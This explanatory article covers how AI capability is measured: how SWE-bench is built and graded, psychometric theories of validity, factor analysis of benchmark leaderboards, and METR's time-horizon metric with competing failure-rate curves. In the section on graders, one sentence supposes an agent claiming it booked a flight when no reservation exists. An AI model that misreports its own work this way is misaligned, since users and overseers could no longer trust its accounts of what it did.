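# Measuring AI capability over long periods and through indirect effects

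## How AI systems are tested, and what a score leaves out

AI capability evaluation means measuring what an AI system can do. Developers, academics and government institutes do this mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. The scores appear in product announcements and have started to matter in law. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect regulators to rely on benchmarks when deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

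Most benchmark tasks are narrow. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists fixing bugs, solving mathematics problems and writing reports as typical examples. The effects people care about often take longer to appear and reach further. An AI system may change how a company works over many months, or very slightly shift what millions of people write. How much we can learn about such effects from the number of short tasks a system completes depends partly on how that number comes about.

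### From a set of tasks to a number

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known test of how well coding agents fix reported bugs. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor and a command line, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The test draws on the public record of open-source software on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user files an "issue" that describes a fault, someone submits a "pull request" with a proposed change, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, merges or rejects it.

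Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The set therefore excludes bugs that were fixed without a test, no matter how much they troubled users.

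Next, the evaluators set the tools and the budget. The agent harness, the software that feeds the model its input and carries out its commands, can change the result a great deal. In the original 2023 runs, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues when a simple search program chose which files it received, and 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human fix had edited. These results are out of date as a measure of AI, but they show why a score measures a model and a harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also makes this point.

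The agent then receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and a codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average. One attempt is called a trial, and the full record of what the agent did is called the transcript.

A grader decides whether the trial succeeded. For the bug fix, the grader is a program that applies the patch, runs the tests that the human fix turned from failing to passing, and runs further tests (the median is 51) to check that the rest of the software still works. Every test must pass. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Programs grade quickly and cheaply, but they reject good solutions that take an unexpected form. AI models can grade open-ended work, but their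 verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human verdicts. Human experts provide the standard for the other two kinds of grader, but they are slow and expensive.

The last step is to average the agent's success rates across all tasks, where the success rate on a task is the share of trials in which the agent solves it. Very different agents can have the same average. A consistent agent that always solves half the tasks and never the rest scores 50%, and so does an erratic agent that solves every task half the time. If each agent gets three independent attempts at each task and a task counts as solved when any attempt works, the consistent agent still scores 50%, but the erratic one scores 87.5%. If all three attempts must work, the erratic agent's score drops to 12.5%. These two measures are usually called pass@k and pass^k, where *k* is the number of attempts. Which one to report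 depends on the use, since a programmer may need only one good patch out of several, whereas a customer expects the right answer every time.

Scores are also subject to sampling noise. If 500 tasks are treated as a random sample, the score of a system with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why. Chance alone may sometimes explain such a change.

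The bug fix is a peer-like task, meaning a bounded task that could equally be given to a human worker or opponent and is scored against what that human would achieve. Designers like such tasks because a program can grade them at low cost, anyone can rerun them on the same frozen copy of the project, and the human result makes the score meaningful to outsiders. However, the human comparison is often weaker than it looks. Eriksson and colleagues note that many benchmarks lack human reference scores. SWE-bench has one finished human patch per task, which shows that a solution exists but not how many other programmers would have found it. Cost also leads designers to use still simpler tests. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter complains that many researchers use short coding puzzles because even SWE-bench is too complex and expensive to run.

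### What happens to the patch afterwards

SWE-bench records whether an agent's patch passes the tests, but not its later effects. In a working project, a maintainer would next read the patch and decide whether to accept it. The patch might or might not help the project ship its next release sooner. Over the following years, other programmers would build on the new code and find the software easier or harder to maintain. If agents take over the small repairs on which beginners used to practise, fewer beginners may learn the trade.

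Work that passes a test can still fail at a later step, such as review by maintainers. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches it asked them to review.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers. By the time developers had moved from autocomplete to autonomous agents, their recorded code changes were up 180%, the number of projects they worked on was up 50%, and releases were up 30%. The economists argue that releases rose less because people still have to do the steps between writing code and releasing it, and extra AI effort cannot easily replace human effort. Across four app marketplaces, they also found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total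 usage.

Maintenance is harder to observe because it takes years, but Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, reproduced two steps of it in an experiment. They took four coding benchmarks, whose tasks include bug fixes, new features and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), deleted the bodies of some functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests and did not already solve the benchmark's original task. An agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent did worse on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the gap, and the clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked its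 inputs and handled errors. The experiment covered only one follow-on change, always made by an agent, and a human maintainer might do better or worse with the same code.

Field data suggest the same thing but don't settle it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports more complexity and automated warnings in projects that adopted coding agents, including projects that gained almost no speed. There is little evidence about the burden over years. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly examined code when it was new or shortly after a team adopted the tools.

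The loss of beginners is still a conjecture at this stage of the example. A coding benchmark could not confirm or refute it, however long it ran, because beginners take no part in the test. Testing the conjecture would require records of who enters the profession and an estimate of who would have entered without agents.

### Three questions that people put to one score

People often use a single percentage to judge what an AI system can do, what it does in use, and what changes because it exists. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety testing in a similar way, into layers for capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Its survey found that most safety evaluations available in 2023 tested capability. It isn't clear that the gap in the other two layers has closed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) cites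 evidence that developers' reporting on social impact is fragmented and often omits environmental impact.

SWE-bench bears most directly on what the agent can do. Under stated conditions it fixes this share of these bugs.

A coding agent's effect in use depends on which bugs people give it and what they do with its patches, and even data from real projects need careful interpretation. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, on average, than human ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that AI-authored requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. These results need not conflict, because the company study compared requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, whereas an overall average also reflects which developers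 use agents and for which tasks. Developers may well give agents the easier jobs. The first study suggests this explanation for Codex, the agent with the fastest merges. Tests before release can also miss some faults that show up only in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example.

An agent's impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose an agent fixes a bug. If a maintainer would have fixed it by hand the next morning, the agent saved an hour, but if nobody would ever have fixed it, the same patch may have spared thousands of users a crash. The benchmark score is identical in both cases, which is one reason to be wary of using capability as a stand-in for consequences. Another reason, given in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), is that models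 with similar capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for the people who use them.

### Four properties of an effect

People often group the effects that benchmarks miss under "long-term" or "societal", which obscures at least four distinctions. An effect is direct if it reaches its final outcome without passing through other people's reactions or intermediate steps, and indirect otherwise. It is concentrated if it falls on a few people or occasions in noticeable amounts, and diffuse if it spreads over so many that nobody would notice their own share. It can be immediate or delayed. It is easy to count if there is a record that observers would read in the same way, and hard to count if there isn't.

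A patch that passes its tests is direct, concentrated, immediate and easy to count. One can change any of these properties and leave the other three alone:

- **Indirect:** the slower reviews at the company above. The extra time arises from how human reviewers respond to AI-authored code, yet it falls on particular pull requests within days, and the timestamps record it.
- **Diffuse:** a small rise in programmers' output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written functions in GitHub code. Their published dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), covers 160,000 developers and comes with an estimate that AI raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Hardly any programmer would notice that in their own work, but the contributions are there to count.
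- **Delayed:** the build-up of complex code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects which adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up for a while and accumulated complexity over the longer run. The complexity sits in the project's own code, where standard programs can measure it.
- **Hard to count:** distress. Reiter, who works on AI for patients, repeatedly sees language models write texts that are emotionally upsetting. The harm reaches one reader, directly and at once, and there is no equivalent of a unit test for it.

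Running a test for longer helps detect delayed effects, but not distress that nobody knows how to score. A better grader would detect that distress, but would still miss a 3.6% change if it assessed one programmer at a time.

### What benchmarks are good for, and two ways they mislead

Benchmarks are good for ranking models, because every model faces the same tasks and the same grader. If the tests are too lenient to all models by the same amount, the percentages are wrong but the ranking is still right. Benchmarks are also good for tracking change. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. These scores can't be placed on the same trend line as the 1.96% of 2023, because the task sets differ. Scores in different fields rise and fall together closely enough for Epoch AI to combine them into one index,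 which it uses to check whether progress has sped up.

Benchmarks also coordinate research by giving separate groups a shared target. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which is otherwise about the limits of benchmarks. They cite the statistician David Donoho's view that such shared targets were the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, and researchers then build harder ones. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer among the successors for longer and more difficult software tasks.

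Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading the percentage as a fact about the world outside the test. That reading can overstate or understate capability. A score overstates capability when developers have, in effect, trained for the test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and that test questions often leak into training data. The sealed test environment also leaves out much of the complexity of real work, such as unclear requests.

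A score understates capability when the agent fails for an incidental reason, such as meeting a CAPTCHA, hitting a limit on how often it may call a service, or running out of budget. Budgets have to be limited. One experiment in which agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000, which nobody will spend on each of several hundred tasks. A score can also be too low because the grader is wrong. Anthropic describes an airline-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked it as a failure.

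One score can contain both errors. The patches that maintainers would have rejected had all counted as successes on SWE-bench, so the score overstated how much of the work was ready to merge. But METR also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. The experiment did not measure how many of the rejected patches an agent could have fixed after one round of comments.

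## What it takes for a score to support a claim about the world

A score can overstate or understate capability only if people interpret it as more than a count of passed tests. Psychologists have long had to justify such interpretations, because they measure traits like intelligence and anxiety that nobody can observe directly. Much of the vocabulary AI researchers now use to criticise benchmarks comes from psychologists' theory of validity.

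### Kinds of validity, tried on SWE-bench

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, sorted the ways of validating a test by what the tester cares about. An employer who tests applicants by having them manipulate blocks cares about how well they will later do the job. If the scores predict that, the test has predictive validity, and the employer doesn't need a theory of why. A tester who cares about the tested behaviour itself, as with a sample of real work, needs content validity, which means that the tasks fairly represent the whole range of tasks in question. Construct validity matters when no single outcome or list of tasks fully defines what the test is meant to measure.

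Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but it is weak evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. If the test measures anxiety, patients with an anxiety disorder should score higher than other people, whereas if it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of such predicted relations a nomological network. Checking the predictions can raise or lower confidence in an interpretation, but it never proves the interpretation correct.

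External validity, a term from the theory of experiments, is the extent to which a result holds for subjects, places and times other than those studied.

SWE-bench has good content validity for tested bug fixes in popular Python projects, but poor content validity for programming as a whole, which also includes design and talking to users. Its construct validity depends on what "software engineering ability" includes. The runs with Claude 2 showed that part of the score depends on finding the right files, and people may disagree about whether that is part of the ability.

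To establish predictive validity, a researcher would need SWE-bench scores for many agents and a later outcome for each, such as the share of its patches still in use after a year. Field studies like the one by Demirer and colleagues compare developers with and without AI tools, so they don't test whether scores predict outcomes. As for external validity, METR's results with maintainers suggest that a success rate measured by one kind of judge does not carry over to another.

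### When tests agree too well

If two measures of the same thing disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) added that measures can also agree too much. It called for convergent evidence, meaning that different methods of measuring one trait give similar results, and discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different traits do not.

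The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, whose validity R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936, is a classic example of a test whose scores failed to support the claim made for them. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states. These parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The correlations therefore gave no sign of a separate social ability.

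Campbell and Fiske attributed many misleading correlations to shared methods of measurement. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because raters who liked a teacher rated that teacher highly on everything. Two benchmarks may likewise correlate because both use multiple-choice questions, or because both use a harness that suits some models better than others. To separate the effect of ability from that of method, an evaluator needs to measure at least two abilities, each in at least two ways. For example, an evaluator could test coding and legal drafting, and have both an AI grader and paying clients judge the work in each.

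### From the score to the decision

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret a score and act on it, rather than of the test itself. On this view, SWE-bench is neither valid nor invalid. Its scores strongly support the claim that an agent fixes a certain share of the benchmark's bugs, but give very little support to the claim that the agent can replace a junior programmer.

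Messick described two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores. Such variance can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam demands difficult reading, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Similarly, a language model might score too low because it handles a strict output format badly, or too high because it saw a test question in training.

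Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Earlier, in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he had treated the quality of a measure as a scientific question and its use as an ethical one. With benchmarks, the two questions are connected because use changes the measurement. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks influence how developers train and fine-tune models. Once a developer has tuned a model for a test, the same ability no longer produces the same score.

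Messick still distinguished harm caused by a bad measure from harm caused by an accurate one. The measure is at fault if a regulator clears a dangerous model because the benchmark omitted the dangerous skill. But if companies stop hiring beginners because an accurate score shows that agents can do beginners' tasks, the harm is a matter for social policy.

Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, he argues that to validate a use of test scores, one should write out every inference between the test responses and the final claim, then check how plausible each is. The guide *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four inferences: from the performance to a score, from the score to performance on other tasks of the same kind, from there to performance in the real world, and from there to a decision.

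Suppose that a model scores 80% on a benchmark of professional tasks, and someone concludes that it will do 80% of such work. In Kane's manner, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. *The model really did complete 80% of the benchmark's tasks.* Graders make mistakes in both directions. Also, some benchmarks of professional work rely on judges who compare two outputs, and the better of two reports may still be unusable.
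2. *It would complete about 80% of other tasks of the same kind.* This follows only if the designers drew a fair sample. They have good reasons to prefer tasks that are easy to collect and grade, and the developer may have trained the model on similar ones.
3. *Tasks at work resemble tasks in the benchmark.* A benchmark task usually arrives with clear instructions and the necessary files. At work, someone first has to find out what the client wants and who has the figures, and this may take longer than writing the report.
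4. *Every task represents the same amount of work.* If the model completes 80 tasks that take a person one hour each and fails 20 that take eight hours each, it has done 80 of 240 hours, or a third of the work.
5. *Jobs consist of separate tasks, so that 80% of the tasks yield 80% of the results.* If a project needs five steps in a row and each succeeds independently with a probability of 80%, only 33% of projects come out right without repairs.
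6. *People will give the model these tasks and use the results.* Nobody knows in advance which fifth of the results will be wrong, so someone has to check all of them. Where checking takes as long as doing the task, an employer gains little by handing it over.

The 80% figure could also be too low for some jobs, because human workers fail at some of their tasks too, and a colleague's comment may help a model fix a failed first attempt. For other jobs, it could be far too high. More tasks of the same kind would make the figure more precise, but they would not correct for the differences between the benchmark and the job.

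### What benchmark designers report

In machine learning, such criticism intensified in 2021. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* and Raji and colleagues' *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* among the works that criticized computer scientists for rarely defining their concepts clearly or validating their measures with evidence. Raji and colleagues defined a benchmark as test data plus a scoring metric that people take to represent particular tasks or abilities. On that definition, a benchmark includes a claim about what the dataset represents, and its designers should give some support for it.

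Wallach and colleagues later divided test design into stages, which Branford and Kraft illustrate with mathematical ability. An engineer may want to know whether a model calculates correctly in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. The designers should first choose one definition for one purpose, then build the test and check it against that definition.

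Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often designers do this. They started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human labels on 50 articles, narrowed them to 522. Human reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The 29 reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark: what it was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, how the designers scored them and what they claimed.

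About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Overall, about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

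Some of the weaknesses arise because designers often reuse human exams for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model works with larger ones.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that its designers called useful for probing informal reasoning. Solving the problems takes reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but they object to inferring "logical reasoning" from that performance.

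Branford and Kraft's conclusion from the review, that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, goes further than the data. The reviewers recorded what designers had reported and ran no validation studies of their own, so an article without evidence of validity may still describe a good test. Their judgements were also uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Validation is neglected outside AI too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, which leaves the construct validity of many popular measures unknown.

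### One ability or several

Newer benchmarks imitate paid work, and companies consult them when choosing a model. If scores on such a benchmark mostly duplicate the information in academic test scores, reporting them separately adds little. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether they do, using a snapshot of the company Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. After dropping sparsely tested models and benchmarks, Zhu had twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.

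Four of the benchmarks were economic. GDPval rates the quality of professional work from head-to-head comparisons, Terminal-Bench v2.1 has command-line tasks, τ³-Banking covers banking procedures, and τ²-Bench tests tool use. The other eight test skills such as answering science questions, solving physics problems and following instructions. The main analyses use only the 96 configurations that had results on all twelve.

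Zhu's structural test relies on factor analysis. Imagine pupils who sit exams in algebra, geometry, spelling and grammar. If the good algebraists are also good at geometry, and the good spellers at grammar, while the two pairs have nothing to do with each other, two hidden abilities would explain the results. If all four marks rise and fall together, one is enough. Factor analysis applies this reasoning to a whole table of correlations. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden variables, called factors, plus a remainder:

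score on benchmark *j* = λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + … + remainder

The *f*s are a model's standings on the factors, and the λs, called loadings, measure how strongly benchmark *j* depends on each factor. The common variance is the part of the variation that the factors account for. The analyst has to decide what the factors mean, because the method doesn't label them.

Zhu compared the data with random numbers to decide how many factors to keep. The largest component of the real scores accounted for as much variance as 9.53 single benchmarks, out of a possible 12, while chance would rarely produce more than 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its chance limit of 1.57, so the test supported keeping only one factor. In a looser analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

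Release date accounts for about half of the variation in this dominant factor (R² = 0.505). Newer models are better at almost everything, so benchmarks would correlate across several generations of models even if they had little else in common. When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set beforehand. The uncertainty interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so data from the 96 configurations don't determine how much of the factor's dominance comes from release date.

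The economic benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule. When Zhu forced the date-adjusted data into three factors, all four loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a set of hard coding tasks and a test of broad knowledge. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, this resembles the case of social intelligence. The tests may be too alike, since one company ran all of them with the same harness. Or the ability may be general, in which case even perfect tests of office work and of physics would rank the models in much the same way. A second method, such as clients' judgements of finished work, would help distinguish these explanations.

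For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. One forecast used only a model's average score on those eleven. The other used its standings on three factors, recalculated each time so that no information leaked from the models whose scores Zhu was predicting. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors reduced squared error by a small amount, 0.037 on standardised scores, but the interval of 0.019 to 0.055 excludes zero. The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks individually.

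The structural test found no distinct economic factor, while the predictive test found information that a single index misses. Zhu presents this as a disagreement, but the results are easier to reconcile than that suggests. A new factor must explain much more variance than chance would, whereas weaker structure can still improve a forecast a little. The extra information isn't specifically economic, since using three factors also improved the forecasts for seven of the other eight benchmarks. The advantage of three factors held for the linear methods, which predicted best, and reversed for methods based on decision trees. Zhu also notes that when one economic benchmark was hidden, the remaining eleven always included the other three. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

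Every outcome in Zhu's study is another benchmark score. Predictive validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense requires an independent measure of what the tester cares about, such as job performance, and Zhu's data don't include hours saved, projects finished or clients retained. The 77% therefore describes how well scores on some of a leaderboard's benchmarks predict scores on another, not the share of real economic performance that benchmarks capture. Zhu explicitly leaves external economic impact out of the study's scope. Wan and colleagues (2026), whose research question Zhu considers closest to the study's own, tested occupation-level benchmarks by how well they predict GDPval, which is also a benchmark.

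### Equal steps on a score

People also use scores to judge how fast AI is improving, which requires that equal steps on the scale mean equal steps of capability. We have no reason to expect this of most benchmarks. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks require reading a spreadsheet. A model that has just acquired this skill may jump from 20% to 80%. Its successor may learn to plan a budget and negotiate with suppliers, which employers value more, but if only ten tasks need those skills, its score rises only to 90%. A graph of these scores would show progress slowing down, but it might have shown progress speeding up if the designers had picked other tasks.

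Statistical adjustments don't remove the problem. Zhu rescaled each benchmark so that one unit equals the typical spread among the models in the sample. This makes twelve different scales comparable, but the unit would change if the sample did. Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, like GDPval's, have a clearer unit, because a given gap in points always means the same odds that judges prefer one output to another. But equal changes in those odds may not be worth the same amount to an employer.

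Combining benchmarks makes an index less dependent on the quirks of any single test. Zhu reports that Ho and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite of this type. The usual method is to give each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d*, assume that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve in *c* − *d*, and find the values that best fit all the results. A ten-point difference then represents the same shift along that curve anywhere on the scale.

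The curve is a choice, however. In the simplest version, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−(*c* − *d*)). If we define *C* = e^*c* and *D* = e^*d*, the formula becomes *C*/(*C* + *D*). Both versions predict identical scores for every model on every benchmark, yet if *c* rises in a straight line over the years, *C* grows exponentially. No benchmark result could show whether *c* or *C* is the true amount of capability. A finding that progress has sped up on such an index is therefore about the index's units, and applying it to capability in general requires further argument.

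Zhu's results show how much the choice of scale can matter. The dominant factor's share of common variance was 74.5% with ordinary scores, 94.5% with only the models' ranks, and 91.8% after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In separate work on a price index for AI services, Zhu removed the benchmarks that showed signs of leaked test questions. The ranking of models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the index shifted by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

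### What an imperfect score is good for

That last example also helps defend benchmarks, because stretching a scale doesn't change how the models rank, and many decisions depend only on the ranking. A buyer choosing between two models for a certain kind of task needs to know which is better, but not by how much. The comparison is most informative when the models were released at about the same time, because the general upward trend can't then explain the difference.

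An imperfect measure can also be good enough for forecasting. The employer with the blocks needs only a stable relation between the scores and later work. Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a crude measure can improve. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. The readings then proved more regular than the sense of touch, and physicists later developed a theory that explained them. Benchmarks could gain credibility in the same way if researchers found relations between scores and outcomes that held across generations of models.

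Such relations can stop holding when developers optimize for the test. Drawing on research on coaching, Cronbach and Meehl explain that if coaching raises both test scores and school performance, the test remains a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. Researchers could check benchmarks the same way, by testing whether models that improve on a benchmark also improve in use. They would need outcome data for many models, and for outcomes that take years, they would have to rely on earlier signs, which they would also need to validate.

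Some decisions also require more than a ranking. A ranking can show which of five agents is best, but an employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a task for a day needs to know whether even the best one is good enough. Judging that requires a measure in units that mean something outside the test, such as hours of work or money.

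## Task length as a measure of capability

METR designed its time horizon metric to express test results in hours of human work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The unit also puts a model that can barely pick out the right file name on the same scale as one that writes whole programs.

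### From human working time to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. A program grades every task.

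To time the tasks, the researchers paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the longer ones, and offered bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so two successes taking one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no measured time.

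They then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. To each model's results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards 0% on very long ones:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^(*b*/ln 2))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a one-half chance of success. The slope *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two is the same step as going from one hour to two. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

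Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Extending the curve to longer tasks

On the original set of tasks, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the curve. The odds of success are 4 at 27 minutes and 1 at 289 minutes, and task length doubles about 3.4 times in between, so *b* is ln 4 divided by 3.4, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds by roughly two thirds. At 16 times the 50% horizon, four doublings beyond it, the odds are about 0.2, so the agent should still succeed about 16% of the time.

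A different curve through the same 50% point can give very different success rates at other task lengths. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The success rate then declines exponentially, P(success) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*), where *t* is the time a human would need and *h* is the half-life, which equals the 50% horizon. A half-life of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, and a success rate of 1 in 65,536 on tasks 16 times as long as the half-life.

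Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how long machine parts last. It can be written as P(success) = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^κ). If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on, so an agent that has got far is more likely to get through the next hour. To pass through both of the points for Opus 4.5, the curve needs a κ of about 0.48. The three models compare as follows:

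| Model of failure | 27 minutes | 289 minutes | 19 hours | 77 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 80% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.48 | 80% | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| Constant failure rate | 94% | 50% | 6% | 0.0015% |

Ord's model fits the 80% horizon badly, predicting 93 minutes where METR estimates 27. METR's estimate is not a direct observation, because METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one fitted curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves could as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models, but doubling the estimate to 54 minutes would still leave it well short of Ord's prediction.

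The data are much less helpful in choosing between the logistic and Weibull curves. METR checked how well various curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and these two did about equally well. They differ most on very long tasks, and none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. An estimate of how often Opus 4.5 would complete a two-week project therefore depends largely on the choice of curve.

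### Whether long tasks are chains of short ones

In Ord's model, a long task is like the five-step project described earlier. A single failure ruins the whole task, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each step. If real work were like this, short tests would be almost enough, because an evaluator could measure the failure rate on short tasks precisely and use it to calculate the success rate for a task of any length.

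One reason to doubt this is that agents can repair their mistakes, so a faulty step may delay them without making them fail the task. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, a later model, the figure was 2 of 32. A single mistake also rarely has serious consequences in the study's tasks, which makes recovery easier than it would be in, say, a negotiation.

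The steps of a long task may also depend on each other. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A more typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. This dependence could make a long task harder than a series of independent steps, because early errors affect later work, or easier, because the agent learns about the system as it goes.

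Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concludes that the failure rate probably isn't constant, and that his earlier model was too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones.

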